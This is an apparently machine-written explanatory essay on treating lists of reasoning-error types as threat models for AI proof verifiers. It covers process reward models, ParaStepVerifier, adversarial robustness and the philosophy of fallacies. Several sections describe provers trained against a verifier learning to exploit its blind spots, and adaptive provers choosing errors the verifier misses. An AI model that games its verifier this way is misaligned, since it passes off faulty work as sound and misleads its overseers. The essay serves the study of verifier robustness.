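# Lists of reasoning errors as threat models for AI verifiers

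## Verifiers, provers and lists of reasoning errors

In artificial intelligence, a verifier is a model that judges whether a written argument is correct. It may accept or reject the whole argument, or score each step. The prover is the model or person that wrote the argument. An error list is a finite, fixed set of named types of reasoning error, such as calculation slips, unjustified steps, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. Papers also call it a taxonomy, a typology or a catalog. Developers can use such a list as a threat model by requiring the verifier to reject every argument that contains a listed type of error.

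Even a one-line proof can be hard to file under a type.

*Claim.* If a and b are real numbers and a² = ab, then a = b.

*Proof.* Divide both sides by a.

The claim is false. With a = 0 and b = 1, both sides of the equation equal 0, yet a and b differ. The proof fails because it divides by a, which may be zero. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), a study of how reasoning models fail at proofs, lists ten error types, and two of them fit. "Hidden Assumption" covers the use of theorems or operations whose hypotheses the prover has not established or stated, and division by a requires that a is not zero. "Boundary Neglect" covers proofs that ignore edge cases and so work only "in the middle", and this proof works for every value of a except 0. The two labels suggest different repairs. The first suggests adding "a is not zero" to the claim, while the second suggests treating a = 0 separately,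 which gives the weaker conclusion that a = b or a = 0. "Premise smuggling", an error type from another list, in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), would also fit.

A verifier can reject this division proof without naming its error, but the name matters when a tester measures detection rates by error type. The detection rate for Boundary Neglect, for example, is the share of faulty arguments of that type that the verifier rejects, and whether the division proof is included depends on who labelled it. Whether an error counts as listed, meaning that it falls under one of the types on the list, can also depend on the labeller. If a list had Boundary Neglect but no Hidden Assumption, one labeller would file the division proof as a listed error and another might call it unlisted.

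The list in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* ends with "Others", for any error outside the ten named types. A catch-all type like this makes a list complete only by definition, and it gives testers no description from which to produce examples.

### Step labels and process reward models

Provers are poor judges of their own work, so somebody or something else has to check it. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested the models of early 2025 on that year's USA Math Olympiad. According to the paper, human contestants typically know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had.

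Checking only the final answer takes the least work. A reward model produces scores used for training or selection, and an outcome reward model bases its score on the final answer alone. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a solution reaching the right answer by a wrong route may score highly, and that training then reinforces the wrong route. A pupil who "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, for instance, gets the right answer by an invalid method. This check is useless for proofs because the problem already states the conclusion.

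A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier trained to score each step of a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the standard form. Let x be a problem and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the steps of a solution. The step label cₜ is 1 if step yₜ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The PRM takes x and the steps up to yₜ and outputs a probability for each value of cₜ. The training data often record only the position of the first wrong step, with n + 1 standing for "no error", because "correct" may no longer have a clear meaning after the first mistake. If the division proof went on to say "so a − b = 0", the new line would follow from the line before it but would still be unfounded.

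A developer has to combine the step scores to judge the whole solution. One option in *Foundations of Large Language Models* is to average them. Averaging is risky for proofs because one bad step invalidates the whole proof, yet a proof with nineteen steps scored 1 and one step scored 0 still averages 0.95.

PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, marks incorrect steps without recording the kind of error. It holds 800,000 human labels for steps in model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Labellers rated each step +1, 0 or −1, where 0 marked a step that was correct but added nothing. In one solution, about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, the model's third step was 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴. This is wrong because 2⁵·10⁴ is 320,000. The labeller rated the step −1 and went no further, since labellers in the second phase of the project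 stopped at the first error. For each step, the released record has the text, the rating and a flag for steps the labeller did not know how to rate, but nothing to distinguish an arithmetic slip from a misapplied theorem.

The rating −1 also covers more than errors. OpenAI told labellers to mark a step as bad if it was wrong, would take pencil and paper to check, was gibberish or off topic, led into an obvious dead end, or relied on a picture that was not there. A false step and a true but badly explained one could therefore get the same label.

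The instructions discuss an example similar to the division proof. A solution to x² + x = 0 states that if x is not 0, one can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0, and then gives x = −1 as the answer. Labellers were to rate the division as good, or perhaps neutral, because the step contains nothing false. They were to rate the answer as bad because it omits the case x = 0. The location of an error, like its name, is therefore partly a matter of convention.

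Human annotation is now one of several sources of step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) names two others: automated judging, in which a model supplies the labels, and rollout-based estimation, in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right final answer. Like a −1 label, a rollout estimate doesn't identify the kind of error. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual training task as classifying steps as correct or incorrect, but it also covers generative verifiers, which can name an error because they write feedback along with their scores.

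An overall score can hide a verifier's failure on neglected cases. If those cases make up 2% of the wrong steps in a test set, a PRM that misses every one of them can still catch 98% of the wrong steps. An error list lets testers break the score down by type and see which types the PRM misses. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), for instance, sorts failed olympiad solutions into types that include circular reasoning, fabricated facts, calculation mistakes and guesses from a few examples, and a tester could measure a detection rate for each. Turning the same list into a claim about what the verifier withstands requires another idea from computer security.

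### Threat models for images and for arguments

A threat model specifies which inputs or attackers a system should withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can test the defender's claim without one. They divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal of an attacker facing a verifier would be to get the verifier to accept a faulty argument. The attacker's knowledge could range from nothing to all of the verifier's weights, and its capabilities are the arguments it can submit.

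Capabilities need a limit. An attacker with none could tamper with the weights of the network directly, and every defence would fail at once.

The standard example comes from image classification. An attacker receives a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and may change every pixel slightly, commonly by up to 8/255 of the brightness scale. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for defences against such attacks, defines the threat model as the set of allowed changes. If x is the original image and D measures distance, the attacker may submit any image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is small. The classifier withstands the attack if it labels every allowed image correctly.

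This bound assumes that such a small change does not alter what the picture shows. If the original shows a cat, so does every allowed image, and the tester knows the right label without looking. Carlini and colleagues concede that the bound is highly limited and matches real attacks badly, but they defend it as a useful exercise because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

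Written arguments have no comparable distance, because closeness in wording does not guarantee that a correct argument stays correct. Replacing one "≤" with "<" can make a correct proof wrong, while rewriting every sentence can leave it correct. A prover also has no original to stay close to. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked where the original comes from when image research limits how much an attacker may change it. They described a range of attackers, from those who must make changes no human can notice to those who may submit anything. A prover is close to the unrestricted end, since it may write anything that reads as an argument for the given claim.

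Researchers studying attacks on language models have already faced the same problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers almost always leave the space of such attacks unbounded. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. A harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreak need not resemble a harmless prompt. They do not discuss proofs, but their reasoning applies fairly well to them, because a verifier should reject an invalid argument whether or not it resembles a valid one.

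An error list is meant to fill this gap. It defines the set as "all arguments with an error of one of these types", much as the image researcher specifies "all images within ε of the original". This is definite enough to test, because testers can collect or write examples of each type and measure how often the verifier detects the error. The right verdict is also known in advance, as it was for the cat, because the verifier should reject any argument with a genuine error. A verifier that rejected everything would pass this test, so any serious claim must also limit false rejections, in which the verifier rejects a correct argument.

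A list of error types is a looser threat model than a bound on pixel changes, in that deciding whether an argument falls under a type takes judgement. Competent readers can disagree, as the division proof shows, whereas anyone can check whether an image lies within the bound by subtracting pixel values.

A list also determines what counts as a refutation. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model can be useful research, since it may show that the defence has limited practical value, but that it does not break the defence, because the developers never claimed to resist such attacks. If developers claim that their verifier withstands ten types of error and a prover gets an eleventh type past it, their claim still stands, even though the verifier has accepted a false proof.

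### Selection and training

The eleventh type matters mainly because verifiers are used to select a model's outputs and to train it, as well as to grade finished work. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* lists both selection and training as uses.

In selection, a prover writes many solutions to one problem and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. OpenAI tested selection with the PRM trained on PRM800K, scoring up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and reported correct answers on 78% of a sample of MATH problems. Selection works well when some of the attempts are right. But if a problem is too hard for the prover and all 1,000 of its attempts are wrong, a verifier that catches 99% of them still accepts ten, and the user receives one of those. More attempts would not help, since each gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong solution.

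Reinforcement learning makes a prover produce more of the kinds of output that are rewarded. If the reward is the verifier's score, a faulty argument that the verifier accepts earns as much as a sound one. Arguments like it then become more common, while the errors that the verifier catches become rarer. This can happen even if the prover has no intention to deceive. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial robustness in general with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

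*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports a small instance. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with rewards for accurate predictions and for reasoning quality as judged by a second model, GPT-4o-mini. The trained model often wrote in an informal "thinking-out-loud" style. The researchers suggest that the judge may have rewarded self-questioning prose as a sign of careful thought, instead of checking whether the intermediate claims were true. A version trained with deterministic checks of those claims scored higher for reasoning. The evidence is modest, because the remark about style is a qualitative impression, the explanation is a conjecture, and the reasoning scores also came from language models. If the conjecture is right, though, the weakness that training found was the judge's tendency to reward a certain style of writing, which is not a type of reasoning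 error and would not fit naturally on a list of them.

Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding such weaknesses in advance. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who deliberately searches for failures may find one far sooner. Training a prover is also such a search, since rewards steer the prover towards whatever the verifier accepts. The extreme case is an adaptive prover, which chooses its errors according to what the verifier misses.

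If a verifier is robust over an error list, meaning that it rejects all the listed errors, its users still need to know what they can conclude about the next argument it accepts. That depends heavily on whether a finite list can be complete, so that every error a capable prover might make falls under a named type rather than the catch-all.

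## What it means to be robust against a list of errors

Some verifiers have an error list built into their definition of a correct argument. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote such a definition as a formula in *Right Is Not Enough* and based a verifier, ParaStepVerifier, on it. They wanted to catch solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

To find out how common such solutions are, they collected 204 competition problems in a dataset called MathOlympiadEval. Two open language models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions, and mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning in three rounds of review. Of the problems, 146 required a final answer and the rest required a proof. The models got 117 of the 146 final answers right (80.1%), but only 58 of those 117 came with sound reasoning (39.7% of the 146). On the 31 final-answer problems from the International Mathematical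 Olympiad (IMO), the models got 13 answers right but produced no sound solutions.

The students sorted the flawed solutions into five types:

- Solution by Guess covers conclusions drawn from examples, a spotted pattern or some other leap. One problem asked for all pairs (a, p), with p prime, that make pᵃ + a⁴ a perfect square. The solution found the four right pairs by trying values of a, but never ruled out others.
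- Circular Reasoning covers arguments that assume what they are supposed to prove.
- Inequality Manipulation Errors covers invalid operations on inequalities.
- Calculation Errors covers arithmetic and algebraic mistakes, including those inside proofs.
- Logical Fallacies covers flawed reasoning "not specifically covered by other categories".

Logical Fallacies is therefore a catch-all type, and it was also the largest, with 59.8% of the errors. Solution by Guess made up another 34.1%. The remaining three types shared 6.1%, or at most twelve in a set of 204 solutions, which is too few to estimate a detection rate for any of them.

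### The product formula

ParaStepVerifier splits a solution into steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. For each error type j there is a detection function eⱼ, which takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns 1 if the current step contains an error of type j and 0 if it does not. With m types on the list, the verdict on step sᵢ is

V(sᵢ) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) ⋯ (1 − eₘ).

If any detector fires, its factor and the whole product become 0, so the step passes, with V = 1, only if none fires. The verdict on the solution is the product V(s₁)V(s₂) ⋯ V(sₙ), so a single failed step is enough to reject the solution, which averaging the step scores would not guarantee.

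The formula also treats every step as essential, which is sometimes too harsh. In one problem from the dataset, a station picks a new password each week from the three it did not use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the task is to find the probability that it uses A in week 7. The solution works through the weeks one at a time and correctly gets 61/243. It then confirms the result with a general formula that has a wrong sign, but it drops a minus sign when substituting n = 7, so the two mistakes cancel. Guo and colleagues count this solution as flawed, and the product formula would reject it too, even though the solution would be correct without the unnecessary confirmation.

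ParaStepVerifier sends each step to a language model with a prompt that lists the error types and requests a verdict, rather than using separate detectors. Unlike the students' list, the prompt's list includes "Trial and Error Approach" and leaves out calculation errors, on the grounds that function calls, which let a model pass work to ordinary software, can often deal with them. But the prompt's final rule is still to reject any step with a calculation error, so it's unclear whether the verifier's threat model includes them.

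Guo and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score. This combines the share of rejected solutions that really are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the verifier rejects, and it is high only if both are high. With Gemini-2.0-flash, a Google model, as the judge, F1 rose from 75.89% for a plain prompt about the whole solution to 83.39% for ParaStepVerifier. They also tried the list and the division into steps separately:

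| Judge | Whole solution, no list | Steps, no list | Whole solution, list | Steps and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.91 | 57.56 | 66.67 | 74.29 |
| o1-mini | 60.75 | 68.64 | 65.16 | 71.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.75 | 71.62 | 77.05 | 82.63 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 75.89 | 73.68 | 82.78 | 83.39 |

For Gemini-2.0-flash, nearly all of the gain came from the list, and dividing the solution into steps without the list slightly lowered the score. For o1-mini, dividing the solution into steps helped more. A list of errors can evidently be useful as a set of reminders, whether or not it works as a definition.

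F1 gives no credit for accepting a sound solution, and most of these solutions were flawed, so a verifier that rejected everything would score about 75% on the 146 problems with final answers. The published scores also cover the proof problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gemini-2.0-flash with the plain prompt did not do much better than rejecting every solution.

### Two definitions of a correct step

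Guo and colleagues first define a solution as sound if and only if each step follows logically from the problem and the steps before it. Their product formula then replaces this logical definition of a correct step with a list definition, under which a step is correct if it contains none of the listed errors.

The two definitions often agree. In one IMO solution, the model established that A + B ≥ C + D and C ≤ B, where the letters stand for longer expressions, and concluded that A ≥ D. This does not follow. If A = 1, B = 10, C = 0 and D = 5, both premises hold but A is smaller than D. The step fails the logical definition, and it also fails the list definition because it is an inequality manipulation error.

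The logical definition and a list definition can disagree about a step such as "f is continuous for 0 < x < 1, so f has a largest value there". The theorem behind this claim requires the interval to include its endpoints. The function f(x) = x, for instance, gets as close to 1 as one likes on this interval but has no largest value there. The step therefore fails the logical definition. In Guo and colleagues' list, only the catch-all type covers it, because it isn't a guess, a circular argument, an inequality error or a miscalculation. Without that type, the step would have passed their list definition.

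The definitions agree on every step only if the list is complete and every listed type is a genuine error. "Trial and Error Approach" may not be one, because a step that tests n = 1, 2 and 3 may be valid. The error comes later, if the solution treats those tests as a proof.

The catch-all in ParaStepVerifier's prompt covers "any flawed reasoning or invalid inference". This makes the list complete, but only by requiring one detector to cover the whole logical definition of an error. The other detectors are redundant if that one works, and if it doesn't, the verifier can be relied on to catch only the named types of error.

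The definition affects what a user can conclude when the verifier accepts a proof. The proof's conclusion is true if every step follows from the steps before it, but if no detector fired, the user knows only that the verifier found none of the errors on its list.

Software developers face much the same choice when they filter what users type into a program. MITRE's *CWE-184*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes products that rely on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. In one example, a program deletes the word "script" to stop attackers from planting code in a web page, and an attacker gets past it by writing the word in capitals. MITRE advises developers not to rely only on detecting forbidden inputs, and to use other checks that identify only good input.

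Checking that each step of a proof follows is the equivalent of identifying good input. Formal languages such as Lean make this check mechanical, since the software accepts only steps that its rules allow. Most proofs are not written in such a language, and translating research mathematics into one can take experts months or years.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply the logical definition to proofs in ordinary prose. A language model first rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them, and then checks each module separately. In one IMO proof, an earlier result showed that a set S could not contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this result as though it showed that all the nonzero members of S had the same sign. That is a stronger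 claim, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier result but not the lemma's version of it. The verifier flagged the lemma by comparing the two statements, which did not require a name for the error.

A verifier given the right question can still give the wrong answer. On 100 research papers containing errors that their authors later corrected, the method missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. For a harder set of research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues added instructions to check that objects are well defined and that the proof uses cited results correctly, and to look for counterexamples. These instructions are effectively a short error list. They direct the verifier's attention without changing what counts as a correct step.

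A list can also inform a verdict without determining it. PathFinder-PRM, the process reward model in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), first estimates whether a step contains either of two types of error, one of which is inconsistency with the question or with earlier steps. It then predicts a score for the step from those estimates. Because the model learns how to combine them, a step can get less than a perfect score even when the model detects neither type of error, whereas the product formula would give that step a perfect score.

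### Average and worst-case detection

No verifier catches every example of a type, so a usable definition of robustness needs a tolerance. Let dⱼ be the detection rate for type j. The verifier is robust over the list, with tolerance δ, if

dⱼ ≥ 1 − δ for every type j on the list.

With δ = 0.05, for example, the verifier must reject at least 95% of the faulty arguments of each type. As before, the claim means little without a limit on false rejections.

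The words "for every type" are important here. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) distinguish two ways to measure the error rate of an image classifier that faces several kinds of attack, such as faint noise and small rotations. The first is to average the classifier's error rates for each kind. The second is to measure its error rate against an attacker who picks the most damaging kind for each image, which is never lower than the average. They consider the second measure more natural for security.

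Suppose a list has four equally common types of error, and a verifier detects them at rates of 95%, 90%, 90% and 60%. On average it misses 16.25% of errors, but a prover that makes only the fourth type gets 40% of its faulty arguments accepted. The verifier is therefore robust over the list only if the tolerance is at least 0.4.

Now suppose 5% of the prover's errors are unlisted and the verifier catches only 20% of those. The last column of the table shows the make-up of the faulty arguments the verifier accepts.

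| Type of error (all figures invented) | Share of all errors | Detection rate | Share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 23.75% | 95% | 6.1% |
| Circular reasoning | 23.75% | 90% | 12.2% |
| Unjustified step | 23.75% | 90% | 12.2% |
| Misapplied theorem | 23.75% | 60% | 48.9% |
| Unlisted | 5% | 20% | 20.6% |

The verifier's robustness over the list is unchanged, and its average miss rate rises slightly, from 16.25% to 19.4%. But an adaptive prover that uses only unlisted errors gets 80% of its faulty arguments accepted.

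Training on the verifier's verdicts shifts a prover's errors from the average case towards the worst case. In the table, unlisted errors are 5% of the errors the prover makes but about 20% of the errors that earn a reward. If the next version of the prover made errors in the proportions shown in the last column, the verifier would miss 38.8% of them instead of 19.4%. Further rounds would push the miss rate towards 80%, although real training is messier.

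Some of the verifier's catches of unlisted errors could be luck, because a detection rate counts every rejection of a faulty argument, including rejections for the wrong reason. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct proofs would probably also reject about 20% of proofs whose errors it cannot detect. Testers can identify lucky catches by checking whether the verifier flagged the right step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) has a separate category, "inaccurate step identification", for cases in which the verifier flags the wrong one.

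An adaptive prover can succeed more often than even the worst type's miss rate, because a detection rate is an average over the examples in the test. Suppose a verifier catches 60% of misapplied theorems in a test with equal numbers of famous and obscure theorems. It might catch all the mistakes with famous theorems and only 20% of the mistakes with obscure ones. A prover that used only obscure theorems would then succeed 80% of the time with a listed error. Tramèr and Boneh's measure accounts for this by letting the attacker also choose the most damaging change within each kind.

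A prover can also choose the type of error to suit each problem. If the verifier missed each of the four listed types on entirely different problems, it would miss at least one listed error on 5 + 10 + 10 + 40 = 65% of problems. If those problems overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 40%. The detection rates alone do not distinguish the two cases.

Errors can also be harder to catch in combination. Tramèr and Boneh prove, for a simple class of classifiers, that mixing noise with rotation can do more damage than either does alone. In proofs, a second error usually gives the verifier another chance to reject the proof. A verifier that misses 40% of misapplied theorems would miss both of two independent ones in the same proof only 16% of the time. But errors can also hide each other. In the password solution, the two results matched despite two sign mistakes, so comparing them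 would not have revealed either mistake.

### False rejections and the length of the list

The obvious response to an unlisted error is to add it to the list. In the product formula, each new type adds a factor, which can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. A longer list therefore cannot increase the number of errors missed or reduce the number of correct proofs rejected. Barkallah and colleagues point out that the same is true of repeated runs if any flagged error is enough for rejection.

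The cost can grow quickly. Suppose that each detector fires wrongly on a fraction f of the correct steps it checks, and that these false alarms are independent of one another. A proof with n steps and a list with m types require mn checks, so a correct proof is rejected with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵐⁿ.

Suppose each detector's false-alarm rate f is 0.5% per check, another invented figure, and a correct proof has 13 steps, the length of the longest solutions in MathOlympiadEval. With five error types, the verifier makes 65 checks and has a 27.8% chance of rejecting the proof. With twenty types, it makes 260 checks and the chance rises to 72.8%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require each detector to give a false alarm only about once in 5,000 checks.

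Independence is a pessimistic assumption, since detectors are likely to misfire on the same difficult or badly written steps. If they always misfired together, the 13-step proof would have a 6.3% chance of being wrongly rejected, however many error types were on the list.

The figure of 0.5% looks optimistic, however. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that strong models had written to recent competition problems. GPT-5, the best of the 29 verifiers they tested, had a balanced accuracy of 86.53% on individual steps, which is the mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. The harmonic mean of the two was 85.83%, which implies that they were about 94% and 79%. Even if the higher figure is for correct steps, GPT-5 wrongly rejected about 6% of them, whereas five independent detectors at 0.5% each would reject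 about 2.5%.

If GPT-5's false alarms had been independent from one step to the next, it would have had at most a 59% chance of accepting a correct nine-step solution. But Pandit and colleagues' scores for whole solutions imply that it accepted at least 86% of the correct ones. Its false alarms were probably clustered, perhaps in solutions that also contained real errors, where an extra objection doesn't change the overall verdict.

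Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Their verifier checks a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds a flaw. They compared this with a single check, using GPT-5-mini and 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. With up to seven checks per proof, the share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. This tradeoff is much better than we would expect from the calculation with independent detectors.

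Some of the additional rejections may have been right. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that the graders had passed. They judged that ten of the rejections identified critical errors the graders had missed, six concerned minor flaws and four were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. A measured false-rejection rate therefore depends on the quality of the human labels as well as the verifier, and can make a strong verifier look worse than it is.

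A false rejection matters less in selection, where the prover can often write another solution, than in training, where it withholds the reward from a sound proof. Under the product formula, long proofs are falsely rejected more often than short ones. With twenty error types and the invented false-alarm rate, a correct five-step proof would pass 61% of the time and a correct thirteen-step proof 27%. Training on those verdicts would favour proofs that pack several inferences into one step, which makes each step harder to check.

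## What logic and philosophy say about listing all errors

People who add a new type to an error list whenever they find an error it doesn't cover may hope that the list will eventually be complete. Logicians have disagreed for centuries about whether that is possible, though mathematicians have settled the question for some formal languages.

### Aristotle, Mill and De Morgan

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* divides thirteen fallacies into two groups. Stock's *Deductive Logic* (1888) sets out both groups with examples. Six of the fallacies depend on language, including equivocation, which uses a word in two senses: no human being is made of paper, all pages are human beings, so no pages are made of paper. The other seven include begging the question and the fallacy of the consequent, such as concluding from wet ground that it has rained.

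According to Stock, Aristotle wanted to list the tricks by which a sophist could appear to win a debate, and he left out open breaches of the rules of inference because a debater who committed one would lose. Stock overstates this a little, since Aristotle's list includes the fallacy of the consequent, which modern logicians would call such a breach. Still, the list resembles a threat model because it covers the errors an opponent could hope to get away with.

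Aristotle's list of thirteen fallacies was incomplete even by his own standards. His *Rhetoric* describes nine spurious lines of argument, and Schmidt (1987), in *On Classifications of Fallacies*, points out that some of them are missing from the thirteen. One of the missing arguments presents a statement as the conclusion of reasoning without giving any. That would probably appear on a modern list as an unjustified step.

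Aristotle also noticed that all thirteen fallacies could go under a single heading, as breaches of the definition of a refutation. That heading covers every bad refutation, but nobody can apply it without already knowing what makes a refutation good.

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), made the most careful case for classifying errors. He conceded that the things that are not evidence for a given conclusion are "manifestly endless", and that nobody can classify them by what they lack. He proposed to classify only what people can mistake for evidence, since these things at least all look like evidence.

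Mill reached his five classes by a series of divisions. If people accept a claim without evidence because it seems obvious, they commit a fallacy *à priori*. If they rely on evidence but have only a muddled idea of what it is, they commit a fallacy of Confusion. If they are clear about the evidence, they may still have the facts wrong (Observation), generalise badly from correct facts (Generalization), or draw a conclusion that their general premises do not support (Ratiocination).

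Secor (1997), in *Mill's Fallacies*, credits this scheme with logical completeness, although she also describes Confusion as a catch-all. Mill thought the scheme would cover even errors that come from bias. He argued that a wish alone cannot persuade anyone, because even the most biased person needs some apparent evidence. If he was right, a complete list of what passes for evidence would work whatever the arguer's motives.

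The scheme is complete only because its classes are so broad. For example, ratiocination covers every case in which general premises fail to support a conclusion, which includes most of what can go wrong in a mathematical proof. Mill did not claim to list every narrower type within each class. After describing the *à priori* fallacies at length, he wrote that there might be several more varieties and that he was opening the subject "without attempting or affecting to exhaust" it.

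Mill also expected trouble in assigning errors to classes. He thought that an error must belong unequivocally to one class if every step of the argument is written out, but most arguments omit something. He took an example from Richard Whately, an archbishop and logician, in which a speaker dwells on the distress of the country and concludes that its government is tyrannical. The speaker may be assuming that every distressed country is under a tyranny, which is false, or that every country under a tyranny is distressed, which could be true but does not support the conclusion. Mill would file the argument under Generalization in the first case and under Ratiocination in the second, but the speaker himself may never have considered which he meant.

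For this reason, Mill admitted, almost all fallacies could strictly go under Confusion. He defined that class by an "indistinct, indefinite, and fluctuating conception" of the evidence, and an argument with an unstated premise nearly always fits that description. In doubtful cases, he placed the error where the human mind was most likely to have gone wrong. That rule may work badly for arguments by language models, because their mistakes need not follow human tendencies.

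The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who published *Formal Logic* four years after Mill's book, wrote that no classification of the ways of arriving at an error existed and, in words that Schmidt quotes, that "it is much to be doubted whether there ever can be". According to *Augustus de Morgan on fallacy* (1999), much of *Formal Logic* deals with arguments in which it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the subject matter or in the form. Like Whately's example, these arguments show that errors are hard to classify, but not that a list must have gaps, because an error that fits two types is still on the list.

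The early twentieth-century Oxford philosopher H. W. B. Joseph gave a reason to expect gaps in any list of errors: "Error is infinite in its aberrations." Martinich (1984) quotes this with approval in *Aloysius Martinich on Informal Logical Fallacies* and adds that there are only a few principles of correct reasoning but an unlimited number of incorrect patterns. Joseph still used Aristotle's classification in his own textbook, though according to Schmidt he complained that the fallacies outside language have no positive description and share only their independence from language.

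The infinite number of possible errors is by itself a weak objection to listing them all, because a finite scheme can cover infinitely many cases. Every whole number is odd or even, and in some logics a few rules generate all the correct arguments. Sceptics therefore need to show that no finite set of rules can do the same for errors. C. L. Hamblin, whose *Fallacies* (1970) revived the subject among philosophers, thought there was "no theory of fallacy at all" of the kind that exists for correct reasoning, but he did not prove that there could never be one.

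### Massey's argument about invalid forms

Gerald Massey, an American philosopher, went further in *The Fallacy Behind Fallacies* (1981). He argued that logicians cannot show that an argument is invalid by pointing to its form, even though their textbooks teach this method.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are all true. A form is a pattern with gaps for sentences, such as "If P, then Q. Q. So P." Logicians call this form affirming the consequent, and it is invalid because some arguments that fit it are invalid. For instance:

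If n is divisible by 4, then n is even. n is even. So n is divisible by 4.

With n = 6, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. But another argument fits the same form:

If n is even, then n is even and greater than 2. n is even and greater than 2. So n is even.

Here P is "n is even" and Q is "n is even and greater than 2". The argument is valid because its conclusion is part of its second premise. Every argument with two premises fits the form "P. Q. So R", which is invalid. If fitting an invalid form made an argument invalid, no argument with two premises would be valid.

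It is therefore much easier to show that an argument is valid than that it is invalid. A logician can show validity by finding one valid form that fits the argument, but showing invalidity by form would require ruling out every valid form that might fit, including those that nobody has discovered. Massey held that this would take a theory of invalidity, which, in the words Schmidt quotes, "has yet to be developed". The one exception he accepted is an argument whose premises are actually true and whose conclusion is actually false, which can be shown to be invalid without such a theory.

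An error type on a list therefore cannot be just a pattern. A checker that rejected every argument of the form "If P, then Q. Q. So P" would reject the valid argument about n being even and greater than 2. The error type's definition would have to add "and the conclusion does not follow in some other way", which is the hard part to check.

One answer to Massey was already available in Irving Copi's textbook *Introduction to Logic*. Copi tested an argument by its "specific form", the form that shows as much of its structure as possible. The specific form of the valid argument above is "If P, then P and Q. P and Q. So P", which is valid. This test works well in a formal language, whose rules determine how much structure there is to show, but in ordinary language nobody can be sure that the analysis has gone far enough. For example, if "walked slowly" and "walked" are treated as unrelated descriptions,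 the argument "Ann walked slowly, so Ann walked" has the form "Ann is F, so Ann is G", which is invalid. In 1967 Donald Davidson proposed that such sentences are about events, so that the premise means "there was a walk by Ann, and it was slow". On his analysis the argument has a valid form, so a logician who relied on the older analysis would have wrongly judged it invalid.

Trudy Govier, a Canadian philosopher, questioned whether fallacies need a formal theory. In *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument* she describes the informal fallacies as common mistakes that nobody can usefully characterise in formal terms. Circular reasoning supports her view, because "P, so P" is valid. Readers recognise it as a bad argument, but even a perfect theory of invalidity would not rule it out. Her reply doesn't help with a misapplied theorem or a conclusion that doesn't follow.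 Those steps are faulty because they are invalid, and Massey thought invalidity was very hard to show.

Govier also considers how generously a reader should interpret an argument. If readers assume that other people are basically rational, they can explain away almost any fallacy by adding a premise and assuming the arguer meant it. In *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* she recommends a modest principle of charity instead, with close attention to the text and its context. She is right that charity needs a limit, because any argument from P to Q becomes valid if the reader adds "if P, then Q". In a proof, though, even unlimited charity would not rescue a bad step, because the added premise would itself need a proof.

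Proofs also weaken Massey's argument because readers can object to a step without showing that it is invalid. The author must show that the step follows, and readers can reject a proof that omits the reason even if somebody else could supply one.

### Which logics allow a complete list

Arguments in a formal language have no unstated premises, and each sentence has a fixed analysis. The question of whether all errors can be listed therefore has a definite answer, which depends on how much the language can express.

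The oldest such language is Aristotle's syllogistic. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that together relate three classes of things. Each of these three statements takes one of four forms: all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, or some A are not B. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the classes can appear in the premises in four arrangements, so there are 256 possible syllogisms, often called moods. If every class has at least one member, as traditional logic assumes, 24 of the 256 are valid. A complete list of the invalid ones therefore exists and has 232 entries.

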